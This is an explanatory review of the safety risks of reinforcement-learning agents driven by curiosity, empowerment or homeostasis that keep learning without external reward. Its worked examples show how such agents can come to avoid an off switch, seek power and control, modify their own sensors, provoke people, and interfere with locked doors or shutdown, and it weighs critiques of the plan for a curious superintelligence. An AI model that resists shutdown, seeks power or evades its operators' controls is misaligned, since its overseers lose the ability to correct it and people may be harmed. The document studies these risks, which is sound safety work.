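# Safety Risks of Intrinsically Motivated Agents That Learn Continually Without External Reward

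## What it means to learn without external reward

In artificial intelligence and robotics, intrinsic motivation means that a machine acts and learns from signals it computes itself, rather than from a score for doing a job. Its program might reward it for meeting something it failed to predict, for having many options open, or for keeping its battery near a set level. The idea comes from psychology. In 1950, Harry Harlow observed that monkeys would work at complex puzzles with nothing offered in return. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) traces the computational work back to this observation.

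Most machines that compute their own drives learn for a while and then stop. A more ambitious design lets the machine keep learning for as long as it runs. Combining the two raises its own safety questions, because people normally steer a learning machine by scoring how well it does its job, and this design has no such score.

### Agents, rewards and endings

Nearly all of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. As an example, imagine a small robot in a flat. The hall has a door on each of its four sides, leading to the kitchen, study, bedroom and bathroom. An unguarded staircase leads down from the study.

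The agent is the program that controls the robot. The state is the information about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which room the robot is in and how much charge its battery has. In each state the agent picks an action, which is to move the robot north, east, south or west. If a wall is in the way, the robot stays where it is. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the agent receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for each step the robot spends mopping in the kitchen and 0 for any other step. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

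Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for each step of delay, and the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E means the average over everything that chance decides. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. An endless run of 1s adds up to 10. With γ = 0.99 the same run is worth 100, so γ sets the agent's horizon, the distance into the future that makes a difference to its choices.

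A terminal state is one after which the agent takes no more actions and collects no more reward. The bottom of the stairs may be one; so is the state in which the owner has pressed the off switch. A robot that collects 1 per step and stops after three steps has 2.71 instead of 10. Nobody wrote a rule about off switches, and yet being off costs the robot 7.29. (If every step brought −1, the same arithmetic would favour an early end.)

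### Who writes the reward

An external reward, such as the one for mopping, is a score that the designer, the environment or a user supplies for performance on a task. An intrinsic reward is a score that the agent computes from its own observations, actions and internal state, without reference to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds the restriction that the calculation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden facts about the environment.

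A learning algorithm treats external and intrinsic reward in almost the same way, since in both cases it receives a stream of numbers and maximises their discounted sum. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) divides the learner's surroundings into an external part, which holds the task, and an internal part, which computes the reward. The two kinds of reward differ in who can control them. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), the designer of a learning algorithm must accept external reward as given but can define intrinsic reward, because it is part of the algorithm.

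So an agent that learns without external reward still has an objective, because somebody chose its drive, wrote it down as a formula and put it into the machine. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "need" for a drive that a designer hardwires into a robot, such as having a charged battery or a good collection of fruit pictures, and treats each need as a purpose of the designer's. An agent with such a drive is as much an optimiser as the mopping robot, but its target is not a job that anyone wants done.

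Researchers draw the line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward in different places. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) classifies a reward for food as extrinsic, because it depends on an external resource, and curiosity as intrinsic. By that definition, a drive to stay charged would be extrinsic. For safety, it matters more whether someone outside the machine grades its work. No user grades the battery level, so a reward for keeping a steady charge should count as intrinsic.

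Four objectives carry most of the safety discussion.

| Objective | What raises the agent's reward | What it might mean in the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Prediction errors, better predictions or new information | Opening a cupboard it has never seen inside |
| Empowerment | Being where its actions have a large, reliable influence on what it observes later | Waiting in the hall, within reach of every room |
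| Homeostasis | Keeping internal variables, such as energy, near set values | Going back to the charger in good time |
| Self-preservation | Continuing to run, or keeping its program unchanged | Staying away from the stairs |

Unlike the others, self-preservation can emerge without being designed in, judging by the lost 7.29. Designers also include it deliberately, even in ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues describe the reward for a standard simulated walking task as a mixture of survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort.

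### Information in bits

Curiosity and empowerment both rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A ten-sided die has about 3.32 bits, because there is more to be unsure about. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47: most of the time the guess "heads" is right, and the toss tells the guesser little.

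Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose a friend rolls a fair six-sided die behind a screen and tells you only whether the number is even. The entropy of the roll is 2.58 bits before the hint and 1.58 bits after it, when three equally likely numbers remain, so the hint carries exactly 1 bit of information about the roll. If the friend had reported the weather instead, the mutual information would have been zero.

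The same calculation applies to an agent and its surroundings, with the agent's action as Z and the next state as Y. In the hall, each of the robot's four actions leads to a different room. If the robot picks among them evenly, an observer who doesn't know its choice has 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will be next, and one who knows the choice has none, so the action provides 2 bits of information about the next state. Belikov works through the same case on a grid. In the kitchen, one action leads out and the other three end at a wall, so there are only two possible results and the action provides at most 1 bit. If the wheels slipped at random, so that the robot's choices didn't affect where it ended up, the figure would be zero however much it moved.

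### Learning with no finishing line

Developers usually train a reinforcement learner's policy and then freeze it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and find it in most of the field's famous systems, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a policy that no longer changed. In continual learning, the agent instead keeps learning throughout deployment, so no fixed point separates training from use.

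Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) formalize the idea of an agent that never stops learning in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They treat an agent as a function from its whole history of actions and observations to its next action, and prove that any such agent can be described as searching through some set of simpler policies, switching between them as it gains experience. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop switching. The definition doesn't specify where the reward comes from, and they note that the reward function could be inside the agent.

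*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for continual learning that an experimenter can check. The agent isn't told which task it is on or when the task changes. It has a single uninterrupted lifetime, with no reset that restores an earlier state or erases the consequences of its actions. And it updates itself while it acts. None of these conditions implies the others. The ban on resets matters for safety because a reset can refill a spent resource, undo damage or rescue the agent from a bad situation it has created, and an agent with one continuous life has no such remedy. Further learning can also change the agent's behaviour after someone has tested it, which is known as behavioural drift.

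Some commercial systems learn in use, but the two described here learn from external reward. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that learns from whether developers accept or ignore its suggestions. They report that it handled over 400 million requests a day and went from deployment to fresh data for the next update in one and a half to two hours. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has had a system that learns to match drivers to riders from how well the rides go.

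Intrinsic reward mostly supplements external reward, commonly as a bonus added to the task score. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the widely used formula as external reward plus β times intrinsic reward, where β is a weight that engineers generally set by hand. The bonus keeps the agent trying new things when the task score provides no feedback. Language-model agents also use such bonuses. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent learning a paint-mixing task in a simulated science laboratory levelled off at a lower score without the intrinsic bonus. Changing the size or type of bonus made little difference to the agent's final score.

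The other common arrangement is pretraining, in which the agent explores on intrinsic reward alone until the experimenters announce a task and external reward takes over. This is closer to learning without external reward, but the phase ends, and a continual learner gets no such announcement. Meinert and colleagues found no published evidence of a single agent that keeps acquiring knowledge independently of task reward, retains it within limited memory and uses it when an unannounced need arises. For now, evidence about the safety of the full combination has to come from mathematics and from agents that have only part of it.

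### Why build such agents

The practical case for learning without external reward is that task rewards outside games tend to be rare, late or hard to write down, and nobody can list in advance everything a long-lived robot will have to do. An agent that learns only from current reward will ignore whatever its current task does not need, and may have lost the chance to learn it by the time a new task requires it. Meinert and colleagues point to an old experiment in which rats learned a maze while wandering through it without food. They did badly until the experimenters introduced food, then almost at once caught up with rats that had found food there from the start.

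The machine counterpart of what the rats had learned is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. A good one should be useful for many tasks. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 24 intrinsic objectives into the same learning system, DreamerV3, which trains its policies largely on experience simulated by its world model. Nine objectives rewarded curiosity, four rewarded what the researchers call entropy, meaning visits to situations the agent has rarely seen, and eleven rewarded competence, the ability to bring about reliably different outcomes. They also compared three ways for the model to represent what it observes: reconstructing the observation, predicting a compressed version of the next one, and matching a compressed version of the present one.

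During pretraining, only the intrinsic reward directed exploration. Task scores trained a separate component and could not influence the world model or the exploring policy. The researchers then measured how well a policy trained inside the world model performed a task before any practice, and how fast it improved with practice.

On 25 simulated body-control tasks, agents that received readings from the body's own joints and explored for a million steps under many of the intrinsic objectives matched an agent trained on the task itself. Craftax, a survival and crafting game that the agent sees as images, was much harder. After five million steps, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained score. Pretraining also sped up later learning of the task. An agent pretrained on Never Give Up, a curiosity objective that multiplies short-term by long-term novelty, scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps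 of task practice, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps, 6.22 times as many, to match the pretrained agent's score.

That ratio leaves out the five million steps of pretraining. With those included, the curious agent used more experience in total, so the gain is real only where exploration without reward is easy to provide and practice on the task is hard to provide, or where one model serves many tasks. Curiosity objectives did best as a group, most clearly when the model reconstructed its observations, though no single objective was best in every setting. Competence objectives did poorly when agents learned from images. Four of these represent empowerment, but they are simplified one-step estimates, so their poor results are weak evidence about empowerment itself. The study tested no homeostatic objectives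 and measured only usefulness. It explains why engineers want intrinsic drives but leaves open how an agent behaves when it never receives any other reward.

### What the operator gives up

External reward lets people steer an agent while it runs. Behdin and colleagues list changing goals among the reasons for learning after deployment. When priorities or regulations change, people's new wishes reach the agent through a change in its reward. For example, a developer who keeps rejecting a certain kind of suggestion from Cursor Tab is signaling that it should stop making such suggestions. External reward also has many flaws. Yu and colleagues warn that a badly written reward invites reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer meant.

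An operator who supplies no task reward cannot use it to signal disapproval. For example, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room. If the owner shouts, the robot treats the shout as just another sound, and if it is driven by curiosity, it may repeat the behavior to hear an unfamiliar sound again.

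Some roboticists are trying to restore a way for people to direct self-motivated robots. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, regard aligning self-motivated learning with human intentions as a largely unsolved problem, and propose using language models to translate those intentions into drives. One model questions the user until the user agrees that it has understood the request. A second turns the request into a weighted list of end states, and a third writes a formula for each end state that falls to zero only once the robot has reached it. These formulas then join the built-in needs in the robot's motivational system. The researchers tested the method on chores such as sorting coloured cylinders, in simulation and on a physical robot. The method is sensible, but it works by giving the robot a task score again, although the score is now called a drive.

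Without such a repair, the operator is left with blunter controls: locking a door, rewriting the drive, or switching the machine off. Each changes what the agent can predict or influence, or whether it keeps running, and its reward may depend on these things. The safety question is whether the agent would learn to interfere with these controls.

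## Curiosity: rewarding what the agent cannot yet predict

Whether an agent learns to interfere with a locked door or an off switch depends on what its drive rewards. A curiosity objective rewards contact with things the agent cannot yet predict. Its three main versions reward the size of the agent's prediction errors, the reduction of those errors, or the information the agent gains. All three would send a robot to an unopened cupboard. They differ in how they reward random events such as coin tosses, and this difference matters for safety. An agent rewarded for the size of its errors can keep earning reward from coin tosses indefinitely, while the other two rewards fade once it has learned the odds.

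### Rewarding mistakes

The simplest version of curiosity rewards the agent for prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built an agent around a forward model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action. Each step runs as follows.

1. An encoder φ turns the current camera image s_t into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s_t).
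2. The agent picks an action a_t. From the features and the action, the forward model predicts the features of the next image, φ̂(s_t+1).
3. The agent acts, and the encoder turns the image that really follows into φ(s_t+1).
4. The agent receives a reward equal to the squared distance between the two, scaled by a positive number η:

r_t = (η/2) ‖ φ̂(s_t+1) − φ(s_t+1) ‖²

5. The forward model trains on what just happened, so the same event brings a smaller reward next time.

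Suppose there are only two features and η is 1. The robot opens a door, the model predicts (0.2, 0.9), and the result is (0.6, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the reward is 0.125. After some practice the model predicts (0.5, 0.6) for the same door, and opening it earns only 0.005. The robot can now earn more by trying another door.

Pathak and colleagues compare features instead of raw pixels because no model can predict where every leaf on a tree will move in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could therefore watch the tree indefinitely. To avoid this, they train the encoder that produces the features on a side task, inferring an action from the images before and after it. The leaves' motion doesn't help with this task, so the features can omit it.

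Pathak and colleagues want this filter to keep both what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver. But guessing the agent's own actions trains the encoder mainly on what the agent controls. A robot with the resulting features might ignore leaves but also fail to notice an approaching car.

### The noisy television

The filter also fails when the agent itself can produce the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent earned an external reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only that reward never found the room, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the television to a random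 channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the room consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture helps reveal which action the agent took. An encoder trained to guess actions may therefore keep information about the picture, even though no model can predict which channel comes next.

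Practice doesn't solve the problem when the outcome is random. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best possible prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. After a thousand tosses, the error is still 0.25. An unexplored corridor may start with a much higher error, but that error falls as the model learns. Once it drops below 0.25, tossing the coin gives the robot more reward, and it will keep giving reward for as long as the robot runs.

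Burda and colleagues make the same point about a more general form of the reward, surprisal, defined as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, the average surprisal still equals the entropy of the next event, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. A poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partial view of the situation can have the same effect even when the world isn't truly random.

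The last of these is a safety concern for anyone who lives with the robot. People are hard to predict and only partly observable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error may gain reward from provoking them, much as it does from pressing the button on the television.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

Learning progress is an older proposal for avoiding the trap. It rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions, so an event has to be learnable as well as surprising. Belikov gives a simple way to compute it. The agent measures its error on an event, trains the model, and measures the error again:

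r = ‖ f_old(s, a) − s′ ‖ − ‖ f_new(s, a) − s′ ‖

where f_old and f_new are the forward model before and after training, and s′ is the state that followed. If the error in a corridor falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent earns 0.3. A further fall to 0.5 earns 0.1. However long the robot stays, the improvements in that corridor cannot add up to more than the 0.9 it started with. Prediction error has no such ceiling.

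An agent rewarded for learning progress should get nothing from a coin whose odds its model already knows, and Belikov counts learning progress as resistant to noise. That is right for ideal learning progress, but a simple calculation can reward the agent for noise. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that toss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05, although it is no better at predicting coins. The same thing happens on the next toss. To avoid this, the agent has to measure its improvement on fresh tosses, which takes more data and computing. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

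Information gain starts from the agent's beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each possible explanation of what it sees, updates those probabilities after each observation, and earns a reward for how far they have moved:

r = Σ p_new(z) log₂ [ p_new(z) / p_old(z) ]

where z runs over the explanations. Suppose the robot finds a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the first toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and the robot earns 1 bit. If it comes up heads, the probability of two heads rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, which earns 0.08 bits. Heads is three times as likely as tails, so the average is 0.31 bits.

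That average is the mutual information between the toss and the type of coin. Belikov separates it from noise by rearranging the definition of mutual information:

H(O) = H(O | Z) + I(O; Z)

Here O is the next observation and Z is what the agent is unsure about. Before the first toss, the total uncertainty H(O) is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits would remain even if the robot knew which coin it had, and the other 0.31 bits are information about the coin. Once a tail has appeared, the total rises to 1 bit and the information falls to zero. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore earns more from the coin once it knows which coin it has, while an agent rewarded for information gain has no reason to continue.

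The reward depends heavily on what Z stands for, though. If Z is the face a die is showing now, rather than a lasting property of the die, every throw of a fair die gives 2.58 bits, forever. Belikov calls this kind of trap "camping on a toy" and argues that it affects all information-based rewards. He doubts that a better objective will solve it and looks instead to features of the environment, such as energy that runs out.

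### Fifty-four games without a score

The noisy television was a small part of a 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, the first large study of agents driven by curiosity alone. The main experiment covered 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. In the main runs, the agents learned only from prediction error. The researchers recorded game scores to measure how well the agents played, but never used them for training.

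They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. In the brick-breaking game *Breakout*, an agent whose only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score, so an end signal can reveal much of the task. Without that signal, any skill at staying alive had to come from curiosity.

Agents whose encoder learned by guessing actions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents whose encoder was a fixed network with random weights did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do even worse. Results were stronger in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

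Burda and colleagues attribute the curious agents' good scores to the games' designers, who arrange a game so that playing well leads to new things to see. In *Breakout*, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent looking for unfamiliar patterns scores points as a by-product. A kitchen is not arranged this way, so the good scores are weak evidence that curiosity would lead to useful behaviour in a home or a factory.

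The *Pong* experiment is a small example of how curiosity can produce unintended results. An agent trained with curiosity rewards controlled both paddles, and its rallies grew longer until they broke the game's software, which began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

### Why the agents avoided dying

The agents learned to avoid dying, which is the finding most directly relevant to safety. Their reward included no penalty for death, and without an end signal, losing a life was just another change in what the agent observed. Burda and colleagues explain the behaviour by noting that death sent the agent back to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it had little prediction error there and earned little reward.

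Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an agent has reached the frontier of what it knows, where it earns 0.5 per step. If it dies, it must replay 20 familiar steps at 0.05 each before it gets back. The discount factor is 0.99. Staying alive at the frontier is worth

0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

and dying is worth

0.05 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99²⁰ × 50 ≈ 0.9 + 40.9 ≈ 42

The agent loses about 8 in total reward by dying, so it learns to stay alive. But the calculation assumes that the frontier stays hard to predict, and a forward model that keeps learning will eventually predict it. The table repeats the calculation for lower rewards at the frontier, with the reward for the replay still at 0.05 per step.

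| Reward per step at the frontier | Value of staying alive | Value of dying and coming back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 41.8 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.7 |

The preference reverses as soon as the frontier pays less than the replay. It reverses much more sharply if the start of the game also leads to an unexplored branch that the agent cannot reach any other way. If that branch pays 0.5 per step after the same 20 familiar steps, dying is worth about 42 and staying at the exhausted frontier is worth 1. The agent would then learn to die on purpose. (For simplicity, the rewards here stay fixed once the agent has made its choice. In a real run they would keep falling.)

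So these agents were avoiding predictable surroundings that gave them little reward, and had no drive to survive. An experimenter could test this explanation by restarting the game in an unfamiliar place after each death. If it is correct, the agents should stop avoiding death and might begin to seek it.

Whether a curious robot in the flat would seek or avoid its off switch therefore depends on what it has learned to expect afterwards. Waking up on the same charger in the same hall would be predictable and earn little reward, while waking up in a new building would earn more. But if the robot treats shutdown as the end, it loses future reward by being switched off, as the mopping robot did, because prediction error is never negative. The section on self-preservation discusses this case and an idealised agent that seeks only knowledge.

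### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Some people hope that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. Elon Musk presented the best-known version of this argument in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company, xAI. According to Fortune (2023), he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

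Musk's argument that a maximally curious AI would be good for people depends on five premises, but he states only the second.

1. Developers can build a very capable AI whose main drive really is curiosity about the universe.
2. That AI will find people more interesting than anything it could have in their place.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
4. Preserving people for this reason means letting them live well.
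5. The interest will last.

Building such an AI is harder than it sounds. An engineer can write down an exact formula for curiosity, but the formula also rewards watching random events such as coin flips and television static. The alternative is to reward a model for behaving curiously, but the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) points out that many different drives would produce the same behaviour. For example, an AI that seeks complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system would also explore jungles and send probes to distant moons. With enough power, it might empty the solar system, because it could then be certain that it knew everything about it. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling maximal curiosity is about as hard as instilling good values, which removes the plan's main attraction.

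Even if developers succeeded, comparing people with planets and asteroids is too easy a test, because a powerful AI could replace people with many things other than empty rock. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in an interview with Musk in February 2026, suggesting that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical, while the information in humanity would be lost. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi objects that an AI that values variety could make the robots different from each other.

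Formal definitions of curiosity make the problem worse, because a screen of random dots could produce more prediction error than a city. Astral Codex Ten expects most such definitions to have a similar superstimulus, something people find boring that scores higher than people do. The blogger thezvi adds that Musk confuses two goals, observing interesting things and understanding the universe. If the goal is understanding, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

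Even an AI that finds people more interesting than every alternative may not treat them well. Astral Codex Ten notes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, yet their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks. It might also decide that studying living people is inefficient, scan them, and run simulations instead. The premise that interest leads to good treatment is the weakest of the five, because rewards for prediction error, learning progress or information gain do not depend on how the observed thing fares.

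Musk's last premise is that the AI's interest in humanity would last, and he has a better case for this one. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* describes human curiosity about a particular question as ending once the question is answered. A reader who finishes a novel doesn't buy it again, but does go back to the bookshop for new ones. Humanity might hold an AI's interest as the bookshop does, because it keeps changing, and Musk argues that a curious AI would want to see what it becomes.

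That reply works only while people keep producing things the AI can still learn from, faster or with fewer resources than anything else it could study. Nobody knows whether this would be true for an AI far more capable than people. The choice of reward also involves a trade-off. A reward for prediction error can last forever, but an agent can earn it by observing random noise. A reward for learning progress, properly measured, resists noise because it ends when the agent stops learning from something, but for the same reason it could eventually stop rewarding the agent for studying people.

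Astral Codex Ten also objects that building curiosity in as the goal itself would make the AI harder to control. If Musk first built an AI that followed orders, he could tell it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it began to hurt people. An AI with curiosity as its built-in goal would have no such reason to obey. After these objections, the argument supports only the claim that a curious AI would have some reason not to destroy a source of information that it had not yet copied or finished studying.

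Musk makes only a limited claim for the idea, telling Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. When Patel asked why an AI that seeks the truth about physics would care about human consciousness, Musk answered that any AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops.

He still held this view in October 2026. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, reports that he named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe. In another Chinese account, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he says a curious AI would be willing to support humanity to see what it becomes.

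These statements describe Musk's hopes and don't show that xAI trains its Grok models with a curiosity reward of the kind defined above. When Patel asked about training, Musk talked about testing an AI's designs against the laws of physics and building tools to trace its mistakes. He also seems to expect less from curiosity than the argument implies. In the Isaacson interview, as 钛媒体 reports it, he said that an AI vastly more intelligent than people would probably not care about them at all. He compared its likely treatment of people to how people treat chimpanzees, leaving them in their habitat without managing their lives.

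## Empowerment: rewarding control over the future

Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. Roughly, it measures how many different futures the agent can choose between and tell apart. Predictable things are easier to control, so an agent rewarded for empowerment may have good reason to stay in a room where it can predict everything, while a curious agent would lose interest.

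Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose drive that would need no redesign for each new task or body. They had noticed that animals, people and states all try to keep their options open, and that good players of the board game Othello prefer positions with more available moves. For anyone who doesn't know what to do, they recommend actions "leading to higher status, more power, money and control". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the aim as unifying such different drives as accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy. The link between empowerment and power-seeking was part of the original motivation for the idea.

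### The best case over all choices

The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is what the agent observes next, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which it might choose its actions. Mutual information depends on those probabilities, and empowerment uses the most favourable ones. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to observations.

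In the kitchen of the robot's flat, only one of the four moves leads out. If the robot chooses evenly among them, it leaves a quarter of the time, and its action provides 0.81 bits of information about where it will be next. Choosing the exit half the time would raise this to 1 bit, the maximum. Empowerment is defined as that maximum, so the kitchen's empowerment is 1 bit however the robot actually behaves. In the hall, an even choice is already the best, so empowerment is the full 2 bits. In a locked cupboard, every move has the same result, so empowerment is 0.

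When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the robot's wheels slip in the hall, so that it reaches the intended room seven times in ten and each of the other three rooms one time in ten. Knowing the action now leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the result, so empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.64, although the robot can still end up in any of the four rooms. A television that changes channel at random can trap an agent rewarded for prediction error, but it adds nothing to empowerment.

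Control counts towards empowerment only if the agent can observe its effects. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with a box on an endless grid, where an agent can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gains from being near anything it can both sense and move.

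In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out that an agent can raise its empowerment in two ways. It can go where its actions have more reliable effects, or it can change its own sensors and actuators. They studied these changes as a model of evolution, but a machine that could modify itself during its lifetime would have the same incentive to acquire another camera or a longer arm.

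### Looking further ahead

The n-step version of empowerment extends the horizon beyond a single step by making A a sequence of n actions and S′ the observation after the last one. The table gives the figures for the flat, assuming that one move in the study takes the robot down the stairs, that it can never come back up, and that its sensors detect only its location.

| Where the robot is | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
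|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Kitchen | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Study | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Bottom of the stairs | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the hall is clearly best. With three steps, the robot can reach all six places from any room, so the rooms are equally good and only the bottom of the stairs has lower empowerment. In a small world like this, a longer horizon removes the incentive to be in a central place but still gives the robot a reason to avoid moves it can't undo.

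The one-step figure is higher in the study than in the kitchen because of the stairs. Falling down them is one more result the robot can tell apart from the others, so it adds to the count even though it is harmful. The figure drops only after the fall, when all actions have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a predator the same way, so that once it has eaten the agent, every action leads to the same observation and empowerment drops to zero. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with death and conclude that maximising empowerment provides a natural drive for "death aversion". The section on shutdown covers whether the off switch counts as such a death.

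In larger worlds, empowerment continues to differ between locations over longer horizons. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent can reach two to five cells in one step, depending on where it starts, and between about 23 and 85 in ten steps. Cells with high ten-step empowerment were mostly those with a short average distance to all other cells.

A longer horizon can also reveal control that a single step misses. In Belikov's example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and learns only at the end whether its two choices differed. Its first action changes nothing it can observe, and its second predicts the result only if the first is also known. One-step empowerment is zero throughout, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the poor results of the one-step estimates that Keller and colleagues tested.

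### Estimating it when there is too much to count

An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and almost 9.8 million of ten. When outcomes are noisy, computing empowerment exactly also requires repeatedly adjusting the probability of every sequence, favouring those with distinctive outcomes, until the value stops rising. This is too much computation for a robot with a camera to do for every state it meets.

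The usual shortcut trains an inverse model, a neural network q that looks at the observations before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. If the guess is reliable, the action must have left a recognisable mark on the world. The agent's reward for the step is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π is its current policy. In the hall, a robot that picks evenly has π = 1/4, so the second part contributes 2 bits. A trained inverse model recognises the move with certainty, its logarithm is 0, and the reward is 2 bits. An untrained model that gives every action a probability of 1/4 cancels the 2 bits and the reward is zero. In the kitchen, leaving earns 2 bits, but the three moves into a wall look the same afterwards. The model can give each of them only 1/3, so each earns 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81, which matches the exact figure for an even choice.

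The average of this reward is a lower bound on empowerment, as Belikov shows. The true mutual information equals the average reward plus a nonnegative term that measures how far the model's guesses are from the correct probabilities. The mutual information under the current policy cannot exceed the maximum over all policies, which is the empowerment. Researchers call the average reward a variational lower bound because they raise it by varying q. A low value may mean that the agent has little control in that state or that its inverse model has had little practice there. An agent that keeps learning can therefore find a place more and more rewarding even though nothing there has changed.

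Continuous movement further complicates empowerment. Without noise, an arm that can stop at any of infinitely many angles has infinite empowerment. Belikov notes that even with noise, a policy can collect more bits by making larger movements, so engineers have to limit the range of the actions.

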